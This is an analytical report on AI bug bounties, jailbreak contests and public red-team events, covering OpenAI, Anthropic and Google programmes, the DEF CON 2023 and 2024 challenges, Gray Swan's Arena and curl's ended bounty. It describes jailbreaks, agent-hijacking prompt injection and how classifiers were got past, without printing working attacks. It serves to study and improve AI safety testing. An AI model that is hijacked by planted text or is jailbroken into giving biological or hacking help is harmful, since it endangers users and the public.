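One prosecution can't show how often companies use bounty payments for cover-ups, because a successful cover-up leaves no court record. This one came to light only after the company changed chief executives. The case is a good reason to let regulators inspect a company's bounty payments, but it is poor evidence about the thousands of ordinary payments.

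### From lawsuits to permission

Defenders of bug bounties can point out that companies and governments now treat people who look for security holes much better than they did 20 years ago. In 2005 the network company Cisco went to court over a researcher's conference talk about flaws in its equipment. In 2008 Boston's transit authority got a court order that stopped three students from presenting their work on its fare cards. Many organisations now publish a disclosure policy, which tells outsiders how to report a flaw and promises not to sue those who follow the rules.

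Bounties contributed to this almost by definition, because a company that invites people to attack its website has to give them some legal permission to do so. But a company can adopt a disclosure policy without paying anybody, and many have. Bounties and disclosure policies may have grown for a common reason, such as companies learning that suing researchers brought bad publicity and left the vulnerabilities unfixed.

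The clearest case of a bounty leading to something larger is Hack the Pentagon, a trial the US Defense Department ran on a few of its public websites in spring 2016. More than 1,400 people registered, and the department accepted 138 reports as valid and distinct. The trial cost about $150,000, roughly half of it in rewards. Ash Carter, the defence secretary, estimated that an ordinary contract for the same work would have cost more than $1 million.

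When Carter announced the results in June, he also promised a permanent way for people to report flaws, and the department published its disclosure policy in November. The trial had lasted less than a month and admitted only registered participants, while the new policy let anybody report a flaw in the department's public websites at any time, but didn't pay them for it. In 2021 the department extended the policy to all of its publicly accessible systems.

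The trial probably helped bring about the policy, judging by the order of events and Carter's announcement. Officials could point to a cheap and uneventful test when colleagues worried about inviting hackers in. But the people who wanted the trial probably wanted the policy too, and might have obtained it more slowly without a bounty. The reform gave outsiders a protected way to report flaws, but no say in which systems the department built or when it put them into use.

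In May 2022 the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring charges under the main computer-crime law for good-faith security research. To qualify, researchers must test in order to find or correct a flaw, try to avoid harm, and use the results mainly to improve security. Looking for flaws in order to extort money from a system's owners does not qualify. Unlike a bounty, the policy can protect researchers whom no company has invited to test its systems.

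The department can still change this policy, which doesn't prevent private lawsuits or prosecutions under state law. The appeals court in Sullivan's case also said it did not need to decide whether a bounty can give researchers legal permission in advance.

The evidence that bounties caused the US Justice Department's 2022 charging policy is mixed. In 2017 the department published advice on designing disclosure programmes so that participants were less likely to break the law, which shows that its lawyers were thinking about permitted testing. But the policy's definition of good-faith research closely follows the wording of a copyright exemption that security researchers won in 2015, and the Supreme Court narrowed the computer-crime law in 2021. Campaigning and litigation probably mattered more than bounties, although two decades of mostly harmless bounty hunting must have made the policy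 easier to defend.

Judge McKeown rejected Sullivan's argument partly because it could put bug bounties at risk. If a company could grant permission after the event, it could also withdraw it then, and an honest researcher might become a criminal for something she had permission to do at the time. Researchers would then have less reason to take part.

A 2020 federal directive required most civilian agencies to publish vulnerability disclosure policies but did not require them to pay for reports. This suggests that the legal reform does not depend on rewards. Bounties may have helped persuade officials that outsiders could be trusted, and officials then gave outsiders permission to look for flaws without requiring agencies to pay them.

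### Why curl stopped paying

The free program curl transfers data over the internet, and many other products rely on it. Its bug bounty began in April 2019 with help from HackerOne and ended on 31 January 2026. Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder and lead developer, described the closure in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) as "an attempt to reduce the terror reporting".

The curl project blamed bounties for giving people "too strong incentives to find and make up 'problems' in bad faith", according to its notice, which was quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*. Volunteers had to spend time disproving each AI-written report that looked plausible. The project said it still valued genuine reports, but would no longer pay for them or help researchers collect a reward elsewhere. It also threatened to ban and publicly ridicule people who sent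 in rubbish.

Stenberg objected to bad reports rather than to AI as such. He knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to corrections, according to *curl Removes Bug Bounties*, a collection of posts about the decision. In May 2026 he wrote that Anthropic had offered open-source developers access to its latest model through the Linux Foundation, as part of a project called Glasswing. Developers with such access can look for bugs themselves instead of waiting for outside reports.

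The project may also have returned to HackerOne in February 2026, a few weeks after the payments stopped, according to an unsigned article on the website CoClaw. If so, curl still receives private reports through a bounty platform but no longer pays for them. Federal agencies can use a similar arrangement.

The project's experience supports Moussouris's warning about capacity, although curl's bounty had run for years before the reports became unmanageable. A team that is ready for a bounty when it opens can be overwhelmed later, because the effort needed to write a report has fallen much faster than the effort needed to check one. At curl, the bounty had begun to compete with security work for the volunteers' time. Researchers could now compare how many genuine flaws people reported to curl before and after the payments ended, though they would have to allow for the rapid improvement of AI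 tools over the same months.

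## What AI companies' bounties pay for, exclude and keep confidential

Software bounties work best when engineers can repair what testers find, and AI companies' public bounties mostly pay for flaws with a clear fix. The companies also pay for some jailbreaks, but mainly through private programmes whose members promise secrecy. None of these programmes has a category for a tester's conclusion that a company should have trained a model differently or should not have released it.

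### Six programmes side by side

OpenAI runs three bounties. The first covers ordinary security holes. The second, the safety bounty, opened to the public on 25 March 2026 and mainly covers agents, which are AI systems that browse, send messages or run code for a user. It pays for reports of text planted by a third party taking over someone's agent, agents doing harmful things on their own, products leaking the company's secrets, and ways around account bans. The third, the biology bounty, offers a prize for a universal jailbreak, a single technique that gets a model to answer a whole set of dangerous questions.

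Anthropic's bounties concentrate on jailbreaks. Its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) requires testers to get past its constitutional classifiers and draw out detailed information about biological threats. These classifiers are separate AI systems that screen conversations with its Claude models. In summer 2026, Anthropic added a programme for jailbreaks that unlock hacking abilities in Claude Fable 5, one of its strongest models.

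Google's bounty for AI products is closer to OpenAI's safety bounty. It pays most for "rogue actions". Particle News' *Google launches dedicated AI bug bounty with rewards up to $30,000* gives the example of planted text that unlocks somebody's smart lock. SecurityWeek listed prompt injection, the general name for planting such text, among the programme's exclusions. The two accounts are consistent if Google pays for the harm an injection causes but not for the injection itself.

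| Programme | Pays for | Leaves out | Who may enter | Top reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI security | Ordinary security holes | Model behaviour that has no effect on security | The public | $100,000, or about $172,000 with bonuses |
| OpenAI safety | Hijacked or harmful agents, leaked company secrets, evasion of bans | General jailbreaks, requests for product improvements | The public | $7,500 |
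| OpenAI biology | A universal jailbreak that defeats a set biosafety challenge | Jailbreaks on other subjects | Accepted applicants | $50,000 |
| Anthropic model safety | Universal jailbreaks that reveal detailed biological threats | Narrow jailbreaks, ordinary security holes | Accepted applicants | $35,000 |
| Anthropic cyber jailbreaks | Jailbreaks that unlock hacking abilities in Fable 5 | Tricks that only reveal Claude's standing instructions | Security researchers | Not stated at launch |
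| Google AI products | Harmful actions by AI products, data leaks, model theft | Jailbreaks, hallucinations, alignment issues | The public | $20,000, or $30,000 with bonuses |

Microsoft has extended its general bounty to all its products and some third-party code, according to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty program*. This broader scope doesn't establish how Microsoft treats jailbreaks.

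Security holes earn by far the most. OpenAI's older rules capped the reward at $20,000. OpenAI's *Security on the path to AGI* announced a large increase in March 2025, and the cap had reached $100,000 by the time the safety bounty opened. In November 2026 the company added bonuses for well-documented reports, for long-standing testers and for flaws in new features. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI aumenta i premi per la scoperta delle vulnerabilità* explained how the largest reward is calculated. An exceptional flaw in a new feature earns $100,000 × 1.30, and a high-quality report multiplies that by 1.15. The top loyalty tier must add another 15%, since the maximum is $171,925.

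Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT* pointed out that OpenAI gave that sum as an illustration and had not paid it to anyone. In another OpenAI example, the reward for a flaw that lets an attacker take over a ChatGPT account with one click rises from $6,500 to $51,577. Before the increase, researchers at Parameter Labs received $5,000 for a flaw that exposed private chats.

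OpenAI has also put more of its own people to work finding vulnerabilities. *The defender's window is closing* describes a security sprint in which more than 250 people used the company's latest models to find and fix them. A company can therefore offer a large bounty and still do a lot of internal work, as Gal-Or and colleagues argued. The sprint was about security, though, and a company could work hard on security holes while relying on outsiders to find harmful behaviour.

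### How OpenAI's rules sort findings

A report to OpenAI's safety bounty must describe a fault in the design or implementation of a current product, show that an attacker could use it to cause material harm, and give clear steps for addressing it. In programme rules quoted by ITPro, OpenAI told testers that it pays for bug fixes and "cannot reward requests for general product improvements".

For planted text that hijacks an agent, OpenAI also requires the behaviour to recur at least half the time. According to *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a critique posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in June 2026, OpenAI's detailed rules allow a less reliable exploit if the impact is high and the tester proves that it was not a fluke.

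The critic thinks the 50% threshold is far too demanding, because somebody who wants help with a weapon needs to succeed only once. An attack that works one time in ten has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts, and planted text that hijacks 5% of the agents that read it would hijack 500 out of 10,000. But an engineer who can't reproduce a fault will struggle to tell whether a repair has worked.

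Suppose a tester spends a month with one of OpenAI's agents and ends up with four findings.

- A planted message makes the agent leak a test user's files in seven attempts out of ten. The safety bounty exists for this kind of fault, and she could earn up to $7,500.
- She gets the model to answer one dangerous question about biology. The public programme excludes this. The private one pays its full prize only for a technique that defeats the whole challenge, and only to people it has already accepted.
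- She notices that some users come to depend on the agent's advice over many weeks and stop checking it. No discrete step would fix that, so OpenAI's offer to consider other flaws case by case probably won't help her.
- She concludes that the agent needed three more months of testing before launch. This isn't a fault in the programme's sense at all.

She can still report the last two to OpenAI. The company's older security rules direct concerns about model behaviour to a separate form, so that researchers can use the reports to improve the model. A good report might change how OpenAI trains its next model, but she would normally earn nothing for it.

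Companies use bounties to buy repairs, and it would be strange to offer one for advice to delay a product, so this sorting isn't evidence of bad faith. But OpenAI will probably receive many more reports about agents that leak data than about rushed launches, whichever problem is worse.

### Why the companies draw the line there

According to SecurityWeek, Google told testers it didn't think a reward programme was "the right format for addressing content-related issues", though it still encourages people to report them. OpenAI makes a similar point about faults that need research before anyone can fix them. A company that paid $500 for every false or offensive answer would mostly be buying more examples of weaknesses it already knew about.

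The companies also exclude harm that people could do without their AI products. Google (2023) ruled out dangerous uses of its AI products that were already possible with other tools, including answering harmful questions when anyone could find the answers online. OpenAI excludes jailbreaks that only produce rude language or information that a search engine would find.

Checking reports takes staff time, and AI tools have made bad reports much easier to write, as curl's volunteers discovered. OpenAI's November bonuses encourage reports that are easier to check. A tester who supplies a reproducible demonstration can earn 15% more. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI said a reliable demonstration isolates the bug and helps engineers fix it. Clubic noted that OpenAI did not explicitly present the new rates as a response to AI-written reports. Anthropic limited an earlier bounty to invited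 testers for a related reason. It said in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) that it wanted to give timely feedback on submissions.

Companies have a stronger reason to be selective with biology bounties. To win one, a tester has to make a model produce detailed information about biological threats, so her proof is itself hazardous. That would justify vetting entrants and keeping the test questions secret even if the company weren't worried about embarrassment.

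Companies can still take faults with no simple fix into account. Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a 0-to-4 scale for rating jailbreaks that help with hacking. Staff add up scores for how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easily an attacker could learn of it. Anthropic treats the result as a minimum, which staff can raise but not lower. They can raise it, for example, because the weakness will take a long time to fix, whereas under OpenAI's safety rules the lack of a fix can disqualify a report.

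The Spanish security researcher Chema Alonso welcomed the severity scale in El lado del mal's *Anthropic Cyber Jailbreak Bug Bounty & Severity Framework (Para Fable o "Mythos")* (2026). Many research papers test jailbreaks only against lists of blocked prompts, and he thought the new criteria would make a jailbreak's real impact easier to judge. He also saw the programme as a big change from when companies treated jailbreaks as unimportant, and noted that OpenAI's ChatGPT bounty still excluded them.

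On this scale, a jailbreak that a trusted tester keeps secret can score zero for ease of discovery, while one that is already public gets the full score. Posting a jailbreak online can therefore raise its severity rating, which makes sense as a measure of danger because more attackers will know about it. It also means that a tester who stays quiet gives the company less reason to hurry. Hirschman made a similar point that complaints are less effective when they come from people who can't credibly leave.

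### Six rewarded reports

According to the Effective Altruism Forum critique, OpenAI's safety bounty had rewarded six reports by June 2026. Its average payout over the previous three months was $250, the lowest amount the programme pays. Quinn's *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty* reported figures from the platform Bugcrowd a few days after the launch, when the safety bounty had rewarded two reports, at an average of $500. The much older security bounty had by then rewarded 417 and was paying an average of $590.95.

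The critique dates the safety bounty to July 2025, but OpenAI announced it as a new programme in March 2026. If the first two rewards averaged $500 and nobody received less than $250, all six must average at least $333. So OpenAI probably paid the first two before the three months that the June average covers, around the launch or earlier. A private phase that began in July 2025 would explain both the early rewards and the earlier date, though OpenAI did not mention one in its announcement.

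The count for the public programme should therefore start in March 2026. Counted from then, OpenAI was rewarding one or two reports a month, rather than the one every two months or so that a July 2025 start would give. If the other four reports each earned the minimum, the company had spent about $2,000 in total on safety rewards.

*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* suggests that the most likely explanation is that OpenAI's systems are already mostly robust. It also suggests that too few people may know about the bounty, or that OpenAI may interpret its rules narrowly to save money. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right, because OpenAI doesn't publish which reports it accepts and rejects, or why.

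Saving money seems the weakest of these explanations. A hundred more rewards at the June average would have cost $25,000, half of one biology prize, plus staff time to check the reports. Robust systems are a reasonable explanation for the small number of rewards for faults that the bounty covers, but six rewards can't show that OpenAI's models resist jailbreaks, because the bounty doesn't pay for those. The rules alone could also keep the number low, since a tester may not bother to submit an exploit that is unreliable or has no obvious remedy.

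Google had paid more than $430,000 for flaws in its AI products by the time it opened its dedicated programme, which is a slight reason to doubt that products across the industry are robust. That total built up over a longer period and under different rules, so the gap between the companies' payouts may have little to do with how safe their products are.

OpenAI could settle much of this by publishing how many reports it rejects and why. Very few submissions would suggest a lack of interest, while many reports of harmful but out-of-scope problems would suggest that the rules are responsible. The critique's author also wants companies to publish examples of accepted and rejected reports and to study whether their bounties help at all, since they may make a negligible difference.

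### What testers may tell the public

The private programmes demand much more secrecy than ordinary coordinated disclosure. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) requires a non-disclosure agreement covering all prompts, model answers, findings and communications. OpenAI published no end date for this duty of confidentiality. OpenAI (2026) kept the non-disclosure requirement in July, when it made the bounty an ongoing private programme and raised the prize from $25,000 to $50,000.

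Participants in Anthropic's model safety bounty may reveal that the program exists and that they take part in it. Without permission, they may not disclose any jailbreak, even one that Anthropic has resolved, or any information about the models and safeguards they tested. Anthropic may use, share or publish their submissions indefinitely, with no further obligation to them.

A member could therefore tell a journalist that she had tested Claude, but not that she had found a serious weakness or that Anthropic had taken five months to deal with it. If her testing convinced her that a model was unsafe to release, she could say so but would have trouble giving her reasons. Testers outside the programme remain free to argue in public, but they have less evidence. Of everything in the companies' rules, this secrecy most strongly supports the charge of co-optation, because it continues after the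 weakness is fixed.

A jailbreak that no longer works on Claude may still work on a rival's model or, in a slightly different form, on the next Claude. That is a good reason to withhold the technique, but a weaker reason to withhold the fact that a fault existed and how long it lasted, since neither would help an attacker much.

Anthropic sets firmer deadlines when it finds flaws in other companies' software. From January 2027 it will give vendors 30 days to fix a serious flaw before it publishes, down from 90, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*. Anthropic argued that developers no longer have to fix bugs at human speed, and that when one model can find a bug, another is increasingly likely to find it too. The argument about rediscovery also applies to jailbreaks, because secrecy protects users less when somebody else will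 soon find the same one. The argument about speed applies less well, since engineers may need to retrain a safeguard, and Anthropic's rule for vendors still allows more time for fixes that are difficult to deploy.

Public databases also contain few jailbreaks. OpenAI's policy for assigning entries in the CVE list of software vulnerabilities excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations and policy bypasses. Private jailbreak bounties have no equivalent of the old bug reports that Chromium and Firefox release, so the public mostly has to rely on what the companies choose to publish.

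Governments may learn more than the public about the faults testers find. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promised to notify officials of significant jailbreaks and to let them test the safeguards it builds in response. It also called for "strong regulation" that would apply equally to all developers of the most capable models. If Anthropic keeps the promise, findings could inform a law even while testers stay silent. That would partly address the concern about faults known only to the company, although voters and campaigners would still not see the findings.

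### What changed after the findings

The best-documented change concerns Anthropic's constitutional classifiers. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that in the first bounty on a prototype, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours over two months trying to get a guarded model to answer ten forbidden questions. Nobody got it to answer all ten, VentureBeat reported in *Anthropic claims new AI security method blocks 95% of jailbreaks*.

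In February 2025 Anthropic put a demo of the system online for a week and invited the public to break it. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports 339 participants and more than 300,000 chat interactions. Four teams passed all eight levels and shared $55,000. One used a universal jailbreak and another used something close to one.

Anthropic later redesigned the system. The original classifiers had cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but they checked the user's messages and the model's answers separately, and some attacks exploited this separation. The new classifier checks both sides of a conversation together. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that this change cut successful attacks by more than half in tests by human red-teamers. A check that uses less computing power now screens all traffic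 first, so the new classifier examines only suspicious exchanges.

| Measure | Original classifiers | Redesigned system |
|---|---|---|
| Extra computing cost | 23.7% | About 1% |
| Effect on harmless requests | Refusals rose by 0.38% | 0.05% refused in a month of use |
| Universal jailbreaks found | One, in a bounty | None in 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts |

Anthropic redesigned the safeguard to catch whole families of attacks, which goes further than repairing one fault. HackerOne had listed at least one of these families among the contest's successful strategies, so the contest probably contributed to the redesign. Anthropic credited "additional adversarial testing" with revealing the weaknesses, but didn't say how much of that testing came from bounties. It also had a commercial reason for the redesign, because the old system made its models considerably more expensive to run and annoyed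 customers by refusing harmless requests.

Testing the new system for 1,700 hours without finding a universal jailbreak doesn't establish that none exists. More than 3,000 hours of testing found none in the prototype either, and then the public found one in a later version within a week. The two tests aren't strictly comparable, because the versions and the questions differed.

There is much less evidence that a bounty affected a release. In May 2025 Anthropic invited testers to try classifiers it had not yet deployed, and offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak. The programme was due to run until 18 May, and on 22 May Anthropic moved the participants to a new bounty on Claude Opus 4, then a new model. Engineers could have used earlier reports, but four days would have left little time to act on a late discovery. Anthropic announced the end of the programme without giving its results.

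OpenAI has published even less about its biology bounties. *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) required a tester to get answers to ten biology and chemistry questions with one technique. The GPT-5.5 version had five questions, all on biology. When OpenAI raised the prize in July 2026, it did not announce whether anybody had won the earlier prizes or what it had changed as a result. A company might double a prize because nobody had claimed it, because somebody had, or because it wanted better applicants.

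The fastest documented change to a safeguard began with a report made outside any bounty program. In June 2026, researchers at Amazon found a way to make Claude Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities that its safeguards should have stopped it from looking for. The US government learned of their report and imposed export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model. By the end of the month, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also flagged more harmless coding requests.

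By Anthropic's account, the finding was minor, and several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities in the company's tests. A tester who had submitted it to a bounty might have received a low severity rating and little or no reward. With the government involved, the same finding led to a new safeguard in less than three weeks, and Anthropic then set up a team to monitor its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. It announced its bounty for hacking jailbreaks in the same post, so in this case the bounty resulted from outside pressure.

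## What jailbreak contests and public red-team events found and changed

Contests and public events are easier to study than private bounties, because their organisers usually want publicity and often release data. Since 2021, participants have found thousands of failures in AI systems. Few lasting changes can be traced to those findings, and the clearest were to two documents, a scoring guide at Twitter and the published description of one open model.

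### Two early contests

In September 2020 a Twitter user showed that the site's image-cropping algorithm kept cutting Barack Obama out of a picture that also showed a white politician. Twitter investigated and confirmed that the algorithm did not treat everyone fairly. In May 2021 it began showing ordinary photographs uncropped, according to its *Sharing learnings from the first algorithmic bias bounty challenge*. Twitter opened its bounty for finding bias in the algorithm on 30 July, after public complaints had already prompted the main reform.

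Rumman Chowdhury, who led Twitter's machine-learning ethics team, had the idea for the bounty at DEF CON three years earlier, according to Tech Brew's *Behind the scenes of Twitter's decision* (2021), and Twitter was the first large company where she felt the leadership might agree to it. HackerOne and the AI Village, a community of hackers and data scientists that organises part of DEF CON, helped to run it. Anyone with a HackerOne account could enter during the eight days it was open. Twitter paid $7,000 in prizes but did not report the number of entrants in its account of the results.

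The winner showed that the algorithm favoured slim, young, feminine and light-skinned faces. Other entrants found that it rarely picked out people with white hair and favoured English over Arabic script. Twitter said entrants had identified harms to groups its own work had not covered, such as veterans and people with disabilities. Twitter published the findings and its scoring guide, which it planned to use to assess the risks of its other models.

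That plan went beyond repairing one fault, so it counts as a small safety reform. But in November 2022, days after Elon Musk bought the company, Twitter laid off nearly all of the ethics team behind it, including Chowdhury. Nicolas Kayser-Bril had already argued, in *Twitter's algorithmic bias bug bounty could be the way forward*, that the programme mostly showed how powerless regulators were. Twitter had opened its code to outsiders voluntarily, so its next owner was free to stop.

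OpenAI launched its ChatGPT Feedback Contest as Twitter's team was disappearing. It asked the chatbot's first users for examples of harmful answers, especially ones that might come up in ordinary use. OpenAI received more than 1,500 entries, but its own testers learned little from them, according to the researcher who spoke to Rethink Priorities. The prizes were worth $10,000 in credits, so a lack of money probably doesn't explain why Twitter seemed to learn more. Twitter had asked about one algorithm, shared the code and told entrants how it would score them. The comparison may unfairly favor Twitter, though, because Twitter publicly assessed its own contest, while the assessment of OpenAI's came from a private conversation.

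### DEF CON in 2023

The US government backed the first large public red-team event for language models three months before it took place. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New Actions to Promote Responsible AI Innovation* (2023) named seven developers that had agreed to take part, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The organisers were the AI Village, the nonprofit SeedAI and Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit Chowdhury co-founded. Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages* reported that the event tested models from eight developers on a platform built by Scale AI.

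Over two and a half days in August 2023, 2,244 people tried to complete 21 tasks, such as getting a model to reveal a hidden credit card number or invent a law. SeedAI had flown in 220 students from 18 states. The organisers' first data release, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, records 17,469 conversations. Participants submitted 6,384 of these for grading because they thought they had succeeded, and graders accepted 2,702.

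The success rate was therefore either 15.5% of all conversations or 42% of submissions. (The organisers gave the second figure as 45%, which doesn't match their counts.) Participants were trying to get bad answers, so neither figure is the chance that an ordinary user would get one.

Participants also chose which tasks to attempt, so the data cover some faults much more than others. They held 2,350 conversations about the hidden credit card number but only 191 about overcorrection, where a model treats people inconsistently out of excess caution about a minority group. Another 414 concerned harmful answers that a model gives in another language but not in English. An organiser can design an event around a neglected fault. Singapore's IMDA, a government agency, has run two challenges focused on the languages and cultures of Asia and the Pacific.

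The broadcaster KQED reported during the event that the companies had promised to use the data to make their systems safer and to release some information early in 2024. The organisers published their report on 3 April, almost eight months after the event, and by then most of the companies had newer models.

Its main finding was that the most successful attempts looked much like ordinary use. People who tell a chatbot about their opinions and circumstances may get the answer they want to hear without trying to manipulate it. Engineers can't easily fix this with a filter because, as Axios' *Hackers force AI chatbots to break their own rules* (2024) explained, the company would have to know what each user intended. This finding supports changes in training and design. The models also tended to match the tone of aggressive users, but did not push them towards more extreme views.

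Outsiders have almost no way to check whether any company made such changes. The organisers did not label the published conversations by developer, and the systems were not equivalent. Some developers supplied research models with little safety training, while others supplied products with extra layers of protection. Outsiders therefore can't test whether a company's next model still has its 2023 failures. The eight competing companies may have agreed to take part only because the results were anonymous. The companies also saw the report in advance, and staff from Google and Cohere helped write it, though the executive summary, reproduced in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), describes the analysis as independent.

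No participating company seems to have publicly named a repair that came from the event, though some may have trained models on the data without saying so. One traceable use of the data was another public test, a bug bounty that Humane Intelligence created from it in 2024, according to *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2025).

Singh and colleagues observed three such events and thought the events helped educate people about AI. But they saw an imbalance of power, because companies let the public judge finished systems but gave it no direct part in shaping systems still in development. The event could hardly have drawn the White House's attention to AI safety, because the White House was already paying attention to it, and the government commitments of 2023 have a longer history.

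### DEF CON in 2024

The AI Village designed its next event to produce evidence a developer could act on. Participants tested OLMo, an open language model from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, combined with a separate filter for harmful requests. The organisers wrote a description of what the system was supposed to do, with claims that were deliberately too ambitious. Participants had to show that the system consistently failed to meet those claims.

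| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Models from eight developers, unnamed in the data | One open model and its filter |
| Participants | 2,244 | 495 |
| What counted as success | One bad answer on a set task | Evidence of a pattern that contradicted the documentation |
| Submissions | 6,384 | 200 |
| Prizes | Three graphics processors worth $4,500 each | $7,400 in cash |
| Changes traced to the event | None known | Several, all to the model's documentation |

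In *To Err is AI*, McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues (2024) describe how this worked from the developer's side. They treated every report as a scientific argument and sent most back at the first stage, usually because the participant had shown one more example of a known weakness. To keep people interested, they added a $50 reward for a good single example, alongside $500 for proof of a wider fault. They stopped paying for single jailbreaks at the end of the first day because so many arrived.

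One security engineer was annoyed when the judges rejected his single jailbreaks. They later began paying $50 rewards for them, which kept him going, but he was annoyed again when they stopped. After several talks with the judges, he learned to document systematic failures. He won $2,350 in all, the largest sum that McGregor and colleagues mention. Their experience gives some support to AI companies that refuse to pay for every jailbreak. It also shows that teaching a good jailbreaker to write good reports takes a lot of staff time. A small judging team at a conference can do this for 495 people, but a company with hundreds of millions of users would find it much harder.

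Another participant, a policy researcher, noticed that the description seemed to endorse using OLMo for legal advice. He showed that the model readily gave such advice and sometimes made things up. The developers changed the documentation during the event to rule out that use.

McGregor and colleagues said the change made responsible users substantially less likely to repeat known failures, such as lawyers citing invented cases in court. That seems too generous, because the model had not changed and the benefit depends on people reading its documentation. The event also partly created the fault, because participants had not seen other documentation that already ruled out legal advice.

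The other findings may prove more useful. Participants found jailbreaks that the developers had not accounted for, and the developers expected the reports to improve the next versions of OLMo and its filter. While processing the reports, the developers discovered that the filter's setting was more permissive than they had expected, which made the system easier to jailbreak. AI Village said in *Announcing Generative Red Team 2 at DEF CON 32* that independent experts would help settle disputes and that all the data would become public soon afterwards. Companies that run their own jailbreak bounties do not promise testers that they will publish the data.

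### Cattell's case against red teaming alone

After running both events for the AI Village, Sven Cattell was unimpressed by how governments and companies were using red teaming. He made his case under the heading "AI Red Teaming is Bullshit" in the first *Hackers' Almanack*, which DEF CON published with the University of Chicago in February 2025. Heads of state and AI executives were gathering in Paris at the time to discuss AI safety, according to Axios' *AI security needs a rework, hacker group says* (2025).

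Cattell wrote that "public red teaming an AI model is not possible" because developers do not adequately document what their models are supposed to do. Red teaming should find unknown problems, which standard tests are not designed to detect, and even the largest company cannot afford tests that cover every use. But a tester who finds something unexpected can only call it a fault if somebody has said what the model is for. Cattell therefore wanted developers to start by stating each model's uses and restrictions. Outsiders would report violations, with statistical evidence, through a permanent disclosure programme, and could challenge the developer's own tests in the same way.

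The two DEF CON events give this argument some support. The 2023 event had no common standard for what the eight systems should do, and nobody can trace a repair to its results. The 2024 event had a written standard, and the developer changed something within two days. But the 2024 event also involved only one developer, which was unusually open and had its staff in the room, and that may have mattered just as much.

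Cattell's claim is too strong for some faults, because nobody needs documentation to know that a model shouldn't help a stranger plan a murder. The claim is more convincing for ambiguous cases such as legal or medical advice, where a company can advertise a model for everything and then call any particular failure a misuse. But even in those cases, a company judged only against its own promises can improve its record by promising less.

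The Almanack's editors went further than Cattell. They wrote that a "collection of great hacks" had not made systems secure, and called for companies to build security in from the design stage. Cattell was evidently still not satisfied with contests after organising two of them. This counts against the theory that such events work as a safety valve, at least for organisers, who see all the reports and what happens to them. Ordinary participants leave after the weekend, and nobody has measured whether the events change what they want from companies or governments.

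### Gray Swan's Arena and stronger models

Gray Swan, a security company in Pittsburgh, runs jailbreak contests as an ongoing business. It opened its online Arena in September 2024, and its Discord channel grew to about 15,000 members. It relaunched the Arena in October 2026 with a $300,000 contest on hijacking AI agents, sponsored by Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. Gray Swan also helps Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind test models before release.

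Gray Swan's largest published result comes from a month-long contest in spring 2025, held with the UK's AI Security Institute. Gray Swan (2025) reported 1.8 million attempts on 22 models and 62,000 successes, and paid $171,800 in prizes. The success rate of about 3.4% is not directly comparable with the 15.5% at DEF CON in 2023, because Gray Swan counted attempts while DEF CON's organisers counted whole conversations, and the tasks, models and participants also differed.

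The claim that models have become harder to break comes from Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive. He told Kahn that contestants in the first Arena competition could jailbreak every vendor's models. Some open models from Chinese laboratories lasted minutes, and the best-guarded models usually lasted about a day. He said the laboratories had since made their models substantially more robust, and that fewer people had the skill to attack them.

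Fredrikson is a supplier talking about his customers' products, and a shortage of skilled attackers benefits a company that can provide them. He also admitted that the Arena's community would be shrinking if Gray Swan had not worked hard to keep people engaged, which is easier to believe because it does not help him sell anything. His admission is another reason for caution, since attacks may succeed less often when the best attackers lose interest.

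If the models really are more robust, contests may have driven the improvement by giving companies thousands of successful attacks to train against. The closest documented case is Anthropic's redesign of its classifiers after the public broke an earlier version. Alternatively, companies may have concentrated on the behaviours that contests score, because their competitors will see the results, and left other behaviours mostly unchanged.

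A contest could cause a real improvement that covers only the tasks in the contest. So researchers need to find out how broad the improvement is and, separately, whether contests caused it.

Measuring how broadly a model has improved would require some tasks that no contest has used. If testers could break the old model on 60% of both the contest tasks and the unused ones, and can break the new model on 20% of both, the improvement is general. If they can break the new model on 20% of the contest tasks but 55% of the others, the company has mostly prepared it for the contest tasks. The same testers would have to spend the same number of hours on each model, without knowing which was which, because a change in the testers could otherwise look like a change in the models.

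The cause is harder to establish. A company could train two versions of a safeguard, one with contest data and one without, and have new testers try to break both. If they proved equally strong, the contest had added nothing to what the company already knew. Researchers could also compare sponsors, who presumably get the most detailed results, with developers that had no access to those results, but sponsors may also take security more seriously in other ways.

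Gray Swan and its sponsors probably hold much of the information needed, including who attacked which version of a model and for how long. Gray Swan promised a paper on the 2025 contest. Peer reviewers can check how a company counted its successes, but results from one month cannot show whether models improved over time. To measure improvement, Gray Swan would have to repeat some tasks from year to year and let independent researchers see the records.

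### From contestant to contractor

Contests also help find people to hire. The new Arena has beginners' challenges and training certificates, and Gray Swan can invite the best performers to work on real testing projects. It also runs private arenas for AI companies, where vetted testers sign non-disclosure agreements and sometimes attack models without their usual guardrails.

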